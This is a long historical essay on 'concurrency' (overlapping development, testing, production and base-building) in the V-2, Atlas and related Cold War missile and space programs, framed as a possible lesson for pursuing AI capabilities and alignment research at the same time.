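# Concurrency in Cold War missile and space programs, and what it implies for AI alignment

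## What concurrency meant and why it was adopted

Concurrency is the practice of starting the later phases of a program, such as production, base-building and crew training, before research, design and testing have finished. The United States Air Force made it the rule in the 1950s for its intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), rockets that can carry a nuclear warhead more than 5,000 miles. The opposite of concurrency is sequential development, or "fly before you buy", in which the buyer finishes and tests a design before ordering production. The Navy's Polaris missile program and NASA's Apollo Moon program, which ran in the same years, also compressed their schedules, partly by means other than concurrency.

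Artificial intelligence raises a similar question about the order of work. AI companies keep making their systems more capable while researchers are still developing alignment techniques, which are methods for making a system pursue what its developers intend or for checking that it does. Whether the missile record is evidence for or against doing both at once depends a good deal on what the missile builders overlapped, and why.

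Take an invented program with four phases. The lengths are made up, and they are the same in both schedules.

| Phase | Length | Laid end to end | Overlapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and design | 3 years | years 0–3 | years 0–3 |
| Flight testing | 2 years | years 3–5 | years 2–4 |
| Production | 2 years | years 5–7 | years 2–4 |
| Bases and crew training | 2 years | years 7–9 | years 3–5 |

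The overlapped schedule has the weapon ready in year 5 instead of year 9 only because the phases share calendar time, not because anyone works faster. But the factory has built the whole run by the time the last test missile flies, so a design fault found in year 4 is already in every missile, and workers must then change the finished hardware (a retrofit). If the retrofits take long enough, they use up some of the four years saved.

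### One word, several practices

People used the word "concurrency" loosely. Foote (1986) counted four meanings in use in *History of Concurrency*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology. All but one, co-production, are relevant to these programs, and writers on the missiles often conflate the three that are.

Strictly, concurrency means carrying out activities at the same time, like those that overlap in the table, even though they depend on one another and would normally be done in sequence.

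In a looser sense, concurrency meant designing all the subsystems of one weapon at once. Major General Osmond Ritland, who commanded the Air Force's missile division from 1958 to 1961, gave the example of Atlas, the first American ICBM, in Air University Quarterly Review's *Aerospace Force in the Sixties* (1960). Engineers tested Atlas airframes while others were still assembling the rocket engines, and built nose cones to survive 12,000-degree re-entry while others put together the guidance packages. A program could work this way and still test the assembled missile before committing to build a force of them. The danger was that the parts wouldn't work together, and Ritland admitted that getting them to do so was harder than getting each part to perform by itself.

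Backup development means paying for a second design or contractor in case the first fails. The Air Force started a second ICBM, Titan, partly because it feared that Atlas's pressurized structure might collapse. The historian Jacob Neufeld, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Schriever, the Atlas ICBM, and the question of concurrency*, calls that fear unfounded. A backup makes it more likely that something works, but it does not by itself speed up the program. If the backup turns out to be useless, the loss is mostly the money spent on it.

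The distinction matters when judging results. If a program succeeds because its second guidance contractor delivered, that is evidence for having backups, but little evidence on whether to start construction before the first flight.

### How the Air Force bought aircraft

The sequence that concurrency replaced was newer than its reputation suggests. Johnson (2002), in *The United States Air Force and the Culture of Innovation*, an official Air Force history, traces the rules back to a 1926 law under which the Army Air Corps, the forerunner of the Air Force, held design competitions on paper and gave the winner a fixed-price production contract. The finished aircraft differed greatly from the drawings, and the Air Corps sometimes spent money on one for years before discovering that it was inadequate. Manufacturers lost money because they could not price a production run from a sketch. In 1934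 the War Department promised Congress that any firm seeking a production contract would have to submit an actual aircraft.

The firm built a prototype, officers inspected it, pilots flew it, engineers fixed what the pilots complained about, and a production order followed. Foote quotes one account that calls this method "safe, sure, and terribly slow". The slowness was also useful, because tooling up the factory took long enough for the service to train people and prepare bases.

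The military departed from this sequence more than once in wartime. In the Second World War, Johnson writes, new aircraft went from the assembly line to combat units and test pilots at the same time, and both found so many faults that the aircraft had to be grounded for modifications. Elliott Converse, a historian of Pentagon weapons buying, told Valceanu (2012) that the Navy and the Air Force tried overlapping development and production again after 1945, and that all the services did so once the Korean War began. Officials sometimes signed production contracts before an aircraft's first flight. Converse had a low opinion of the results in Korea.

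The Air Force didn't think much of them either. In 1951, with the Korean War on and many of its aircraft unusable, it set up a study group whose members included Colonel Bernard Schriever, later the head of the ICBM program. According to Johnson, the group thought fly-before-you-buy too slow for the emergency and the wartime method far too wasteful, and proposed a compromise. The service would skip the experimental prototypes and go straight to a production line, but run the line slowly until the testers had found the design faults, and only then speed it up. This became known as the Cook-Craigie plan, after two generals, Orval Cook and Laurence Craigie. (Johnson dates the formal Cook-Craigie procedures to March 1954, though the idea is already in the 1951 paper.)

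Aviation Week (1956) named Convair's F-102A interceptor as the first aircraft that the Air Force ordered under the plan. GlobalSecurity's *F-102 "Delta Dagger"* reports that 42 aircraft were under procurement before the first one flew in October 1953, and that this first aircraft showed the poor performance engineers had expected before it crashed on 2 November. Convair had to reshape the airframe to cut its drag near the speed of sound, and the much improved version first flew in December 1954, according to NASA. Slow early production is useful because it limits how many aircraft are built in the wrong shape, but it doesn't help get the first shape right.

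This was roughly where Air Force thinking stood when the ICBM arrived: planned overlap, with a brake on it.

### Why a missile did not fit

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and coasts the rest of the way. Guidance is the equipment that steers it during the burn so that it coasts to the target. A stage is a section with its own engines and propellant that drops away once empty. Liquid propellant is a fuel and an oxidizer kept in separate tanks and fed into the engine in flight. Solid propellant is fuel and oxidizer mixed into a single block, which can sit in the missile for years, ready to fire.

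A handful of aircraft prototypes could make dozens or hundreds of test flights, but a missile could fly only once. The builder therefore needed something like a production line before testing could properly begin, and Johnson concludes that the old prototype stages "simply had no meaning" for missiles. There was also no pilot to describe what went wrong, and usually nothing left to inspect, so engineers relied on radio signals from the missile in flight. They had to decide before the launch which measurements to send, and then apply the lessons to missiles already in production. Ritland wrote that all the Air Force's missile programs ignored prototypes "in favor of assembly-line production from the outset".

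Ground equipment was another reason to adopt concurrency. Ritland estimated that only about a fifth of a complete missile system left the ground. The rest was launch pads, propellant tanks, control centers and miles of wiring. A new bomber could use existing runways and hangars, but a new ICBM needed a new base, which took a long time to build.

This reasoning justifies a production line for test missiles, since without one there are no tests. It does not justify ordering the operational force, or building its sites, before the tests have settled the design. The Air Force did that too. Ritland reports that construction of Titan's underground silos began before the first Titan had flown. The Air Force could instead have produced missiles slowly and flown them until the design was settled, as the 1951 group recommended for aircraft, and then started building the silos. That would have been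 a sequential program with unusually expensive test missiles. It would have taken longer, and the belief that there was no time ruled it out.

### The hurry

The belief started with warheads. An early atomic bomb weighed too much for any rocket then in prospect, and it had to land closer to its target than any guidance system could promise. Thermonuclear (hydrogen) weapons changed both sums. The first American thermonuclear explosion, in November 1952, was no weapon. Bair (2003), in *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States*, describes a device weighing over 65 tons and as big as a building. But it showed that the physics worked. Schriever heard about the results early in 1953, Johnson relates, and within days went to Princeton to ask the mathematician John von Neumann whether a much smaller version would follow. Von Neumann thought it would,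 and soon. A light warhead needs less thrust, and a very powerful one can miss by miles and still destroy its target, so two of the worst engineering problems shrank together. (Surviving re-entry remained.)

In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested its own thermonuclear device. Bair thinks this put the Soviets ahead, because their design used dry fuel and could readily become a usable weapon. That is generous, since the Soviet explosion was only a small fraction as powerful as the American one. Still, American planners most feared a rival with a deliverable hydrogen weapon and an interest in rockets.

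Von Neumann then chaired a committee on strategic missiles, known as the Teapot Committee, which reported in February 1954 that the Air Force could deploy Atlas by 1960 if it accelerated the work. The members were very able scientists, but their finding deserves some caution. Bair points out that Trevor Gardner, the Air Force official behind the committee, had filled it with people who already favored ballistic missiles. On 14 May 1954 the Air Force made Atlas its highest research and development priority, and in August Schriever took command of a new organization in California to build it.

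All of this came more than three years before Sputnik. In the summer of 1957 American radar in Turkey tracked the first successful flight of a Soviet ICBM, and on 4 October the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. Bair argues that the shock did little to speed up the American program, which was already going as fast as it could. But he also says that the government had cut the program's funding by a fifth just before the Soviet launches, so perhaps it could have gone slightly faster. The shock had a larger effect on the number of missiles, which rose from the 20 or 30 originally planned to closer to 1,000. That is a serious change for a concurrent program, because every additional missile the factory builds before the design settles is another one to retrofit.

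Fear of surprise attack added to the pressure. Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute the Air Force had helped create, told officials that a Soviet first strike might destroy up to 85 percent of American strategic bombers on the ground. In November 1957 a presidential advisory group, the Gaither Committee, took up his argument and urged that missiles enter service sooner.

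Gardner summarized the policy as "We have to buy time with money." That describes the trade fairly, as long as money is the only thing given up to save time.

### Where the word came from

Schriever coined the term "concurrency" in early 1958, by Foote's dating. The practice was older, since Atlas had by then been under way at top priority for more than three years. According to Johnson, Schriever needed a handy word for outsiders because he was spending enormous sums in peacetime and had to justify himself to Congress, which the managers of the wartime crash programs had seldom had to do. Johnson adds that the word helped give Schriever's organization an aura of competence that protected it from detailed scrutiny. Schriever's and Ritland's accounts of concurrency therefore come from men who knew the programs extremely well but were also selling them.

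The missile programs differed from earlier programs more in the extent of their overlap than in planning it from the start. Foote credits the Teapot Committee with proposing concurrent scheduling, and cites an account in which earlier overlap was mostly an expedient, with managers starting production early to catch up when a program fell behind. On this view, planning the overlap from the first day was new. The F-102 is evidence against that, since the Air Force planned its overlap too. In the missile programs, the overlap included bases, ground equipment and crew training as well as production. The 1951 group had wanted to keep production slow until the tests were done, but the missile programs gave up that limit to meet the deadline.

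The idea had critics almost from the start. By the end of the 1950s they included RAND economists, who wanted thorough testing before production. The idea spread anyway, and the term became less specific as it did. By 1986, Foote found, "concurrency" meant little more than any overlap of development and production, with or without the special authority and top priority that Schriever had thought essential.

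### The five programs

Most of the evidence comes from four missiles and one space rocket.

| Program | Purpose | Propellant | Start | First flight | First operational use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | First American ICBM | Liquid | 1951 (top priority 1954) | 1957 | 1959 |
| Titan I | Two-stage ICBM, begun as a backup to Atlas | Liquid | 1955 | 1959 | 1962 |
| Minuteman I | Cheaper ICBM, kept ready to fire in silos | Solid | 1958 | 1961 | 1962 |
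| Polaris A-1 | Navy missile for launch from submerged submarines | Solid | 1956 | 1958 | 1960 |
| Saturn V | NASA rocket for the Apollo Moon landings | Liquid | 1962 | 1967 | 1968 |

For Atlas, Titan and Minuteman, the last column gives the year the first missiles went on alert or the Air Force declared the first unit operational. This military declaration of readiness did not prove that the missiles would work. For Polaris, the column gives the year of the first submarine patrol, and for Saturn V, the year of the first flight with a crew. "First flight" means the first launch of a test vehicle, whether or not it succeeded.

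Counting in calendar years, the four missiles went from first flight to operational use in one to three years. The F-102 took three years, even though it could use existing runways. It first flew in 1953 and entered service in 1956, according to the 163d Attack Wing's *Convair F-102 Delta Dagger*.

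## What the programs inherited from Second World War rocketry

Atlas went from top priority to operational use in five years, which was fast for a weapon that had to cross an ocean, but its engineers built on earlier work. Germany had fired ballistic missiles at London in 1944, and American companies had been studying them since the war. The more of the work others had finished before 1954, the less we can attribute the fast development to the overlapped schedule.

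### What the V-2 had solved, and what it had not

The German V-2 missile was 46 feet long and carried a one-ton warhead about 200 miles. The German Army developed it at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, under an artillery officer, Walter Dornberger, and a young engineer, Wernher von Braun. In *The German V-2*, Dornberger (1963) recalled that in March 1936 he set the requirements at twice the range of Germany's most famous long-range gun and a hundred times its explosive. That required an engine with 55,000 pounds of thrust, but the team's largest produced 3,300. Nobody on the team knew how to build the instrument that would shut the engine off at exactly the right speed, and the accepted view was that a finned body could not fly stably faster than sound.

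On 3 October 1942, after two failed launches, a V-2 flew 118 miles. Its engine burned alcohol with liquid oxygen. A turbopump (a pump driven by a small turbine) forced both liquids into the engine at high pressure, so the tanks could be light. Gyroscopes (spinning wheels that hold their direction) sensed when the missile tilted, and vanes in the exhaust steered it back.

Before the big missile flew, the team tested much of its guidance, one of the hardest parts, on a smaller rocket called the A-5. The A-5 came down by parachute, so engineers could sometimes repair it and fly it again. It first flew with the full guidance system in October 1939, and another 70 to 80 launches followed by late 1942, according to All World Wars' *Technical Data on the Development of the A4 V-2*.

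An intercontinental missile had to fly much faster. The V-2's top speed was around 3,400 miles per hour, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *V-2 with Meillerwagen*, while Atlas would reach about 16,000. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so each pound of Atlas's nose cone would come back with roughly 22 times as much energy, most of which would turn into heat as it slowed down.

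The V-2 was also inaccurate. Dornberger had asked for an error of no more than 0.3 percent of the range, or about half a mile. By his own count, only 74 percent landed within an 18-mile circle, which he blamed partly on drifting gyroscopes. The V-2 had only one stage. His planners had drafted a larger missile to cross the Atlantic, but he stopped that work in the autumn of 1943 because the V-2 still had too many faults.

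### Production before the design was ready

By then the Army had spent years preparing to mass-produce it. The V-2 was a concurrent program long before anyone used the word.

In November 1938, almost four years before the V-2's first successful flight, the Army's commander ordered a factory for the missile at Peenemünde. When war broke out, he moved the date for military use forward from 1943 to September 1941. The Smithsonian historian Michael Neufeld calls the factory "ill-conceived" in *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*. Finishing it by mid-1941 would have required nine thousand construction workers. The deadlines also left the engineers no time to perfect a single large injector, the part that sprays propellant into the engine's chamber, so they used eighteen small ones.

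Hitler approved production of the V-2 in December 1942, based on one long flight. Dornberger recalled that his engineers issued about 60,000 design changes between when they thought they could freeze the design and the end of the war. Germany built nearly 6,000 V-2s in 1944 and 1945, so there were about ten changes for every missile.

The team had missed some of the worst faults because, until August 1943, it fired the missiles out over the Baltic. Each missile carried a bag of dye, and observers assumed that an intact missile had come down wherever they saw dye on the water. After a British air raid on Peenemünde that month, the Army moved the tests to Poland, where the missiles flew over land, and found out how many problems remained.

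Dornberger reports that 10 percent of the first production missiles lost thrust and fell back on the launch site, 20 percent exploded on the way up, and 40 percent flew the whole course but blew up two or three miles above the ground. That leaves about 30 percent that arrived in one piece. These were test and training shots, and he gives no such breakdown for missiles fired in combat. He counts 3,745 launches between September 1944 and March 1945, including 580 for tests and training. Michael Neufeld (2020), in *The Myth of the German "Wonder Weapons"*, puts the total nearer 3,000 and says only that many failed in flight.

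The engineers traced the late explosions to the skin near the nose, which heated up, fluttered and burst when the missile re-entered the thick air. A riveted cuff around the weak section helped noticeably, but they worked this out only in the last months of the war, when the V-2 was already in use. In the meantime the break-ups had forced a second compromise. The Army fitted a very insensitive fuse, because a sensitive one might have gone off when a missile broke up in the air. Dornberger wrote that the usual result was "a big hole in the ground", as many warheads buried themselves before exploding.

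Dornberger believed that the V-2 came at least two years too late because Hitler had withheld support until July 1943. Neufeld, who went through the wartime files, disagrees. He found only three occasions, all in 1940, when fights over priority seriously disrupted contracts for crucial parts, and he thinks those fights delayed the missile by a few months at most. The long delays came from the difficulty of the engineering. The Peenemünde assembly line was nearly ready in August 1943 but the missile was not, and an earlier factory would have turned out defective missiles sooner. Neufeld has the better evidence, and Dornberger partly concedes the point when he complains that Hitler forced the V-2 into action before it was fully developed. The air raid, the move to a new factory and shortages of ground equipment also held up deployment, so design problems explain only part of the lost year.

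### Mittelwerk

The new factory was the Mittelwerk, a set of tunnels in a mountain near Nordhausen in central Germany. The SS, the Nazi organization that ran the concentration camps, sent prisoners there in August 1943 to enlarge the tunnels. The prisoners slept inside while the blasting went on day and night. By the end of the winter, 3,000 had died, and the SS had sent another 3,000 who were sick or dying to other camps, where they died.

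In all, the SS sent about 60,000 people to the Mittelbau camps, and an estimated 20,000 to 25,000 of them died, according to Michael Neufeld's *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor* (2020). He attributes at least 10,000 of these deaths to the V-2; prisoners in the same camps also dug tunnels for aircraft factories. V-2 attacks killed a little over 5,000 people, about half the number who died producing the missile.

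The program's leaders had already chosen to use this labor before the air raid. Neufeld found documents showing that in the spring of 1943 Dornberger and the managers of the Peenemünde factory willingly took up a proposal to use camp prisoners, and that the SS set up a small camp inside one of the factory's buildings that June. Dornberger did not mention the prisoners in his 1963 account. The V-2's builders treated missile production as so urgent, and the prisoners' lives as so unimportant, that the prisoners had no barracks above ground until the spring of 1944, so Trevor Gardner's later phrase about buying time with money does not fit the program.

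### From Peenemünde to Saturn

Much of the V-2's engineering staff stayed together after the war. *The Saturn Management Concept* (Bilstein, 1974), a history written for NASA, traces the group from 1932, when von Braun began work for the German Army with one mechanic to help him.

In September 1945 about 120 of the Peenemünde engineers started work for the United States Army at Fort Bliss, Texas, where they fired captured V-2s. In 1950 the Army moved them to Huntsville, Alabama. There they developed the Redstone, a battlefield missile descended directly from the V-2. It first flew in August 1953, for only 8,000 yards. In 1956 the Army set up a new agency around them to finish Redstone and build Jupiter, a missile with a range of about 1,800 miles. A modified Redstone put the first American satellite into orbit in 1958, and the group also began designing the first Saturn rocket for the Army.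 On 1 July 1960 the core of the agency, over 4,000 people with $100 million worth of equipment and rocket hardware, became NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, with von Braun as its director.

Von Braun's group brought working habits as well as knowledge. His laboratory chiefs settled most technical questions by consensus in meetings with him, as they had at Peenemünde, and the laboratories passed to NASA nearly intact. The group also preferred to test a rocket piece by piece, which later caused an argument over how to test the Saturn V.

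German engineers influenced Saturn much more than Atlas. The Air Force had employed some of its own after the war, but Schriever told a congressional inquiry that it had deliberately let them disperse into industry, some of them to Convair, which built Atlas. Atlas drew on German work mainly through documents and engines.

### From the V-2 engine to the Moon rocket

The link between the V-2's engine and the later ones was the manufacturer North American Aviation, whose engineers examined several V-2 engines and converted the design from metric to American measurements. The University of North Dakota's *Technical Information* on the Saturn IB rocket credits this work with leading to the company's rocket division, later called Rocketdyne. (It dates the work to the war itself, which is probably too early.)

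Rocketdyne's first large engine was the booster for Navaho, a supersonic cruise missile that the Air Force never put into production. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Rocket Engine Evolution* traces the engine's development into those for Redstone and then for Jupiter and Thor, the latter being the Air Force's own intermediate-range missile.

| Engine | Thrust in pounds | Rocket | Main changes |
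|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 | About 56,000 | V-2 | First large liquid-fuel engine in military use |
| XLR43 | 75,000, later 120,000 | Navaho booster, Redstone | American design based on the V-2's |
| S-3D | 150,000 | Jupiter; Thor used a close relative | Kerosene in place of alcohol; chamber wall made of fuel-cooled tubes |
| H-1 | 165,000, later 205,000 | Saturn I and IB, eight on each | S-3D with more thrust |
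| F-1 | 1,500,000 | Saturn V, five on each | Same general layout, far larger, with a new turbopump |

Thrust rose almost thirtyfold between 1943 and 1968. *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* (McCutcheon, 2020) attributes this mainly to higher combustion chamber pressure. Atlas belongs to the same family, and its engines used the same model of turbopump as those of Thor, Jupiter and the early Saturns, according to a later part of that series for the Aircraft Engine Historical Society.

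The time each engine took suggests how much this inheritance helped. Leonard Bostwick, who managed engines at Marshall, reckoned that a new liquid-fuel engine needed five to seven years, because each stage would bring up problems nobody could specify in advance. Yet Rocketdyne test-fired the first H-1 less than four months after NASA signed the contract in September 1958. It could do that because the H-1 was largely a reworked S-3D. The F-1 took much longer. Rocketdyne began work on it in the 1950s, before there was a Saturn V to put it on, and it first flew in 1967.

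The upper stages of Saturn V departed more clearly from the V-2 line of engines because they burned liquid hydrogen, which that line had never used.

### MX-774

Atlas got its structure and steering from an American project, MX-774. In 1946 the Army Air Forces, which became the Air Force the following year, paid Convair to study a missile with a range of 5,000 miles. According to Spaceline's *Atlas A Fact Sheet*, Convair's engineers, under Karel Bossart, began by reading every German missile document they could find. Convair then received about $2 million to build ten MX-774 test missiles. In 1947 the Air Force canceled the project to save money. Convair used the remaining money to launch three missiles in New Mexico, in July, September and December 1948.

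The V-2 steered with vanes in its exhaust, which reduced its thrust by 17 percent. Bossart's team instead mounted the engines on swivels to steer by redirecting the exhaust itself. The V-2 also had separate propellant tanks inside an outer shell. In MX-774 the outer skin was the tank wall, and gas pressure inside helped keep it stiff. Atlas took this much further, with steel so thin that the empty airframe weighed less than 2 percent as much as the propellant it held. Bossart's third idea was a nose that separated in flight, so that only the warhead had to survive re-entry.

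The MX-774 made only three short flights, which are limited evidence for its design. Convair's *MX-774 Ground to Ground Missile* (1948), a progress report to the Air Force, described the first two missiles as "launched successfully", a weak standard of success. The San Diego Air & Space Museum's *The V-2 and Project MX-774* rates the tests only partly successful, but says that the third missile climbed to 30 miles and showed that the new features could work. Not all of the ideas were original. The American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had patented the swiveling engine, and German engineers had tried it on some V-2s.

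For more than three years after the cancellation, the United States had no intercontinental missile project. Convair used its own money to keep working on pressurized tanks, steering and warhead separation, and the Air Force still paid for some guidance research. According to Jacob Neufeld's official history of Air Force ballistic missiles (1990), RAND concluded in December 1950 that long-range missiles were technically feasible, citing advances in engines and guidance. In January 1951 the Air Force hired Convair again for the study that became Atlas.

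### How mature was rocketry in 1954?

Running production alongside testing is fairly safe when the basic ideas have already worked somewhere, but much riskier when they haven't. The state of rocketry in 1954 therefore matters a good deal for any comparison with AI alignment.

| Idea | Earliest demonstration | State when Atlas got top priority in May 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Large liquid-fuel engine with turbopump | V-2, 1942 | Used in war; American successors flying |
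| Gyroscopic guidance | A-5, 1939 | Working, but not accurate enough for 5,000 miles |
| Swiveling engine | Some V-2s; MX-774, 1948 | Flown |
| Skin that doubles as a pressurized tank | MX-774, 1948 | Flown on a small missile |
| Lighting an upper stage in flight | Small rocket on top of a V-2, 1949 | Flown, at small scale |
| Light hydrogen warhead | Bulky test device, 1952 | Predicted with confidence |
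| Nose cone for intercontinental re-entry | None | Sound theory by 1953; no tested design |
| Solid-fuel motor for a long-range missile | None | Not yet powerful enough |

For propulsion and structure, urgency therefore sped up the engineering, which had been severely underfunded since 1947. It did not speed up the science, because the main ideas were already at least five years old. The National Park Service calls Atlas "essentially a highly evolved version" of the V-2, which is a fair description of the engines, but the airframe owed more to Bossart.

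Michael Neufeld thinks the V-2 brought forward the intercontinental missile and the space rocket "by as much as a decade" (interview in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program*, 2019). This is an expert's judgment, not a calculation, but even half that gain would equal the time Atlas took from 1954 to operational use.

Still, a successful demonstration was far from a usable weapon, and people at the time disagreed about how advanced rocketry was. Some Air Force officers dismissed RAND's 1950 finding as "highly theoretical". They had some reason for doubt, given the missile they wanted. The 1951 study called for one that would carry an 8,000-pound warhead 5,000 nautical miles and land within 1,500 feet of the target about half the time. As a share of range, that was roughly sixty times stricter than the standard Dornberger had set for the V-2, which it never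 met. The prospect of a hydrogen warhead later relaxed the accuracy requirement but did not improve the gyroscopes.

Two entries in the table were real research problems in 1954, and scientists worked on them while the missile programs were under way. Polaris and Minuteman both depended on high-energy solid fuels, which came only in the second half of the decade. Re-entry was the more pressing problem for Atlas. By 1953 the aerodynamicist H. Julian Allen had shown that a blunt nose would survive better than a sharp one, because it pushes a strong shock wave ahead of it and leaves much of the heat in the air. But nobody knew what to make the nose from, and Theodore von Kármán, the Air Force's former chief scientific adviser, wrote in 1954 that the heat barrier was much more formidable than the sound barrier had been. The Air Force gave Atlas its highest priority that year, before anyone had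 shown that a nose cone would work.

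## How the Atlas program overlapped research, testing, production and base-building

The Teapot Committee wanted Atlas quickly, but its February 1954 report advised the Air Force to temporarily stop building most of it. The members doubted that Convair had the staff or the right approach to finish the missile. They recommended a review of up to a year to find the fastest way to build a working weapon. During the review, Convair should cut back production of full-scale test missiles and postpone detailed design of the guidance system. Work on the engines, basic guidance research and the test range could continue, presumably because the program would need them whatever the missile's final design.

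### Settling the size first

The pause made sense because the hydrogen warhead had made the old design obsolete. The committee relaxed the 1951 study's accuracy requirement from 1,500 feet to between two and three nautical miles, eight to twelve times looser. According to the Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)*, the Air Force's research command learned in 1952 that warhead weight would soon fall from 7,000 to 3,000 pounds with no loss of explosive power.

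Convair planned a missile 90 feet long with five engines. Schriever had a new company, Ramo-Wooldridge, review the plan. Its engineers found that Convair's nose cone would get so hot on re-entry that nobody could reproduce the conditions in a laboratory, while a blunt one would stay cool enough to test. According to Johnson, the blunt design also halved the weight at the top of the missile, from about 7,000 pounds to 3,500. Each pound removed there reduced the missile's total weight by about 63 pounds, so the whole missile shrank from 460,000 pounds to 240,000, with three engines instead of five.

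Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas* (2009) instead credits the smaller design to hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific in 1954, which showed that a warhead might weigh as little as 1,500 pounds. Both probably helped. Johnson's saving is so close to the one forecast for the warhead that his figure may well include some of it.

At this stage, the aircraft industry complained that Schriever was too slow. Frank Collbohm, the president of RAND and a former employee of the aircraft maker Douglas, told people that Atlas was ready for production engineering. Convair and its allies said that Schriever's scientists were holding it up with endless studies. If the Air Force had listened, Convair would have tooled up to build a missile nearly twice as heavy as necessary.

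Atlas was less rushed than its reputation suggests, at least in 1954. In the early 1950s the Air Force's headquarters staff had wanted to develop the engines, fuselage, guidance and nose cone before building a test vehicle. Schriever's organization instead decided how big the missile had to be, then overlapped almost everything else.

### Schriever's organization

Schriever's new organization, the Western Development Division, started out in a former Catholic school in Inglewood, near the Los Angeles airport. The Air Force's purchasing command put an office alongside. Ramo-Wooldridge, the third member of the group, was the most controversial.

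Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge had left Hughes Aircraft to found Ramo-Wooldridge in September 1953. The company did the Teapot Committee's paperwork, and both founders sat on the committee. Ramo and Trevor Gardner had once lived in the same apartment building. The committee recommended that "an unusually competent group of scientists and engineers" direct the program, and the Air Force hired Ramo-Wooldridge to be that group. This looks like a conflict of interest, although Schriever had an argument for it.

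The job was systems engineering, which means deciding what each part must do so that all the parts work together, and settling the conflicts between them. One such conflict is whether to improve the guidance, which adds weight and cost, or to carry a more powerful warhead, which doesn't have to land as close to the target. For an aircraft, the Air Force left such questions to a single prime contractor, such as Boeing for the B-52 bomber. Witze explains in *USAF's Missile Program* that no company in 1954 could have known enough about all the technologies in a ballistic missile to fill that role. Schriever also thought that Convair was keeping guidance and electronics for itself although it had little experience in either. And he believed that good scientists wouldn't work for civil service pay.

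He therefore hired a separate contractor for each major part. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Atlas Ballistic Missile Program* lists Convair for the airframe, North American for the engines and General Electric for the nose cone. General Electric shared the guidance contract with AC Spark Plug, and Lockheed flew a separate rocket, the X-17, to test re-entry. Convair kept the job of assembling the missile. (For some parts Schriever also hired a backup contractor.)

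These companies all designed their parts at the same time, each assuming that the others' parts would meet their specifications. Ramo-Wooldridge was responsible for catching those that didn't. It met the contractors formally every month and could issue "technical directives", binding instructions to change the work. Its Air Force funding grew from about $830,000 in the year to June 1955 to over $10 million the following year.

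The contractors resented Ramo-Wooldridge because they did not want to show their best ideas to a talented company that might soon compete with them. In February 1955 the Air Force banned it from making hardware, but this did not fully reassure them. Johnson reports that in April 1955 Convair and others were still refusing to put Ramo-Wooldridge on the distribution list for required documents, a serious problem for a company whose job was to know what everybody was doing. Colonel Edward Hall, Schriever's senior rocket engineer, agreed to join only on condition that Ramo-Wooldridge had no authority over him or his contractors. Hall thought that its scientists couldn't do the job because building a ballistic missile was not "a scientific job". He had a point about the engines, which mostly required patient engineering, but Ramo-Wooldridge's analysis had caught the problem with the nose cone.

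### Fewer approvals

Buildings took the longest to approve. As late as September 1955, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Command and Control*, a request for a new facility from Schriever's office was reviewed in turn by his parent command, Air Force headquarters, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Bureau of the Budget and Congress. Once the money arrived, his parent command also reviewed the design criteria, and a district office of the Army Corps of Engineers awarded the construction contract. No program could start its bases early under those rules, since military construction normally waited eighteen months or more before the money was certain, according to Witze.

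Schriever laid out the approval process for Gardner, who was appalled. Johnson counts 38 approvals or concurrences in it, while Jacob Neufeld (1990) counts 42 reviewing authorities. In September 1955 Gardner set up a committee to simplify the process, under Hyde Gillette, an Air Force budget official. Schriever was a member, and later said that he and Gardner had "loaded" it with people who would come up with the right answers.

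Defense Secretary Charles Wilson approved the resulting Gillette procedures on 8 November 1955. From then on, Schriever's organization wrote a single development plan each year covering the budget, factories, test sites and bases. Only two committees had to approve it, one in the Air Force and one in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. By Neufeld's count, the number of reviewing authorities fell from 42 to 10. The average time to issue a contract for an industrial facility fell from 251 days to 43 by 1958.

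The purchasing office in California could now issue letter contracts of any amount, which let companies start work before the two sides had agreed on the terms. The money for bases came as a lump sum, and Congress reviewed the details afterward, when the Air Force reported how it had spent the money. The Air Force could also set earlier completion dates for buildings, even if that raised their cost.

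The Atlas program skipped some paperwork that it turned out to need. Ramo-Wooldridge's engineers often preferred to persuade a contractor to make a change rather than issue a directive, so companies altered their designs without any record in the contract. When purchasing officers negotiated final terms, they found that the companies' work did not match what the Air Force had ordered, and the program had set aside no money to cover the difference. In June 1956 an investigating committee concluded that almost everyone had been "more interested in getting his work done fast than in observing regulations". Schriever fought the tighter rules that followed, but agreed that November to submit cost estimates for the directives.

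### The calendar of decisions

When a program overlaps its phases, its managers can't wait for every test before making the next decision, so they have to work out in advance which decisions can wait for evidence. In October 1954 Schriever's organization drew up a calendar of "decision dates" for this purpose. One version had six headings: nose cone, guidance and control, propulsion, an "engine test vehicle", the fully guided missile, and a general category.

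Some of the planned dates show how closely the designers meant to run decisions and tests together.

| Part | Planned decision | Related test |
|---|---|---|
| Nose cone for the engine test vehicle | Freeze the design, October 1955 | First flight of a re-entry test rocket, January 1956 |
| Nose cone for the fully guided missile | Freeze the design, September 1956 | Re-entry test flights from January 1956 |
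| Guidance specifications | Complete them, July 1955 | Tests of radar tracking with aircraft, May 1956 |
| Final guidance design | Settle it, July 1956 | Tests of the complete guidance loop with aircraft, March 1957 |

To "freeze" a design is to stop changing it so that a factory can build it. The engineers would freeze the early nose cone three months before they had flight evidence on re-entry. The risk was modest because the vehicle carrying it was meant to test engines. For the fully guided missile, they would wait until eight months after the first re-entry flight. This is a sensible way to overlap work because the commitment that was hardest to undo came after the most relevant test.

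The guidance schedule was tighter. The engineers would write detailed specifications ten months before testing the tracking equipment, and settle the final design eight months before testing the whole system together. They reduced the risk by choosing the less ambitious of two approaches. Schriever's organization wanted inertial guidance, which works entirely on board the missile, but knew it would take a massive research program. So the first Atlas would use radio guidance, with ground stations tracking the missile and helping to steer it. Convair had been developing radio guidance from the start.

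The engines were the least risky part of the Atlas program. Butz notes in *The USAF Missile Program, A Triumph of Orderly Engineering* that earlier programs such as Navaho had brought them almost to their final form before work began on the three-engine Atlas.

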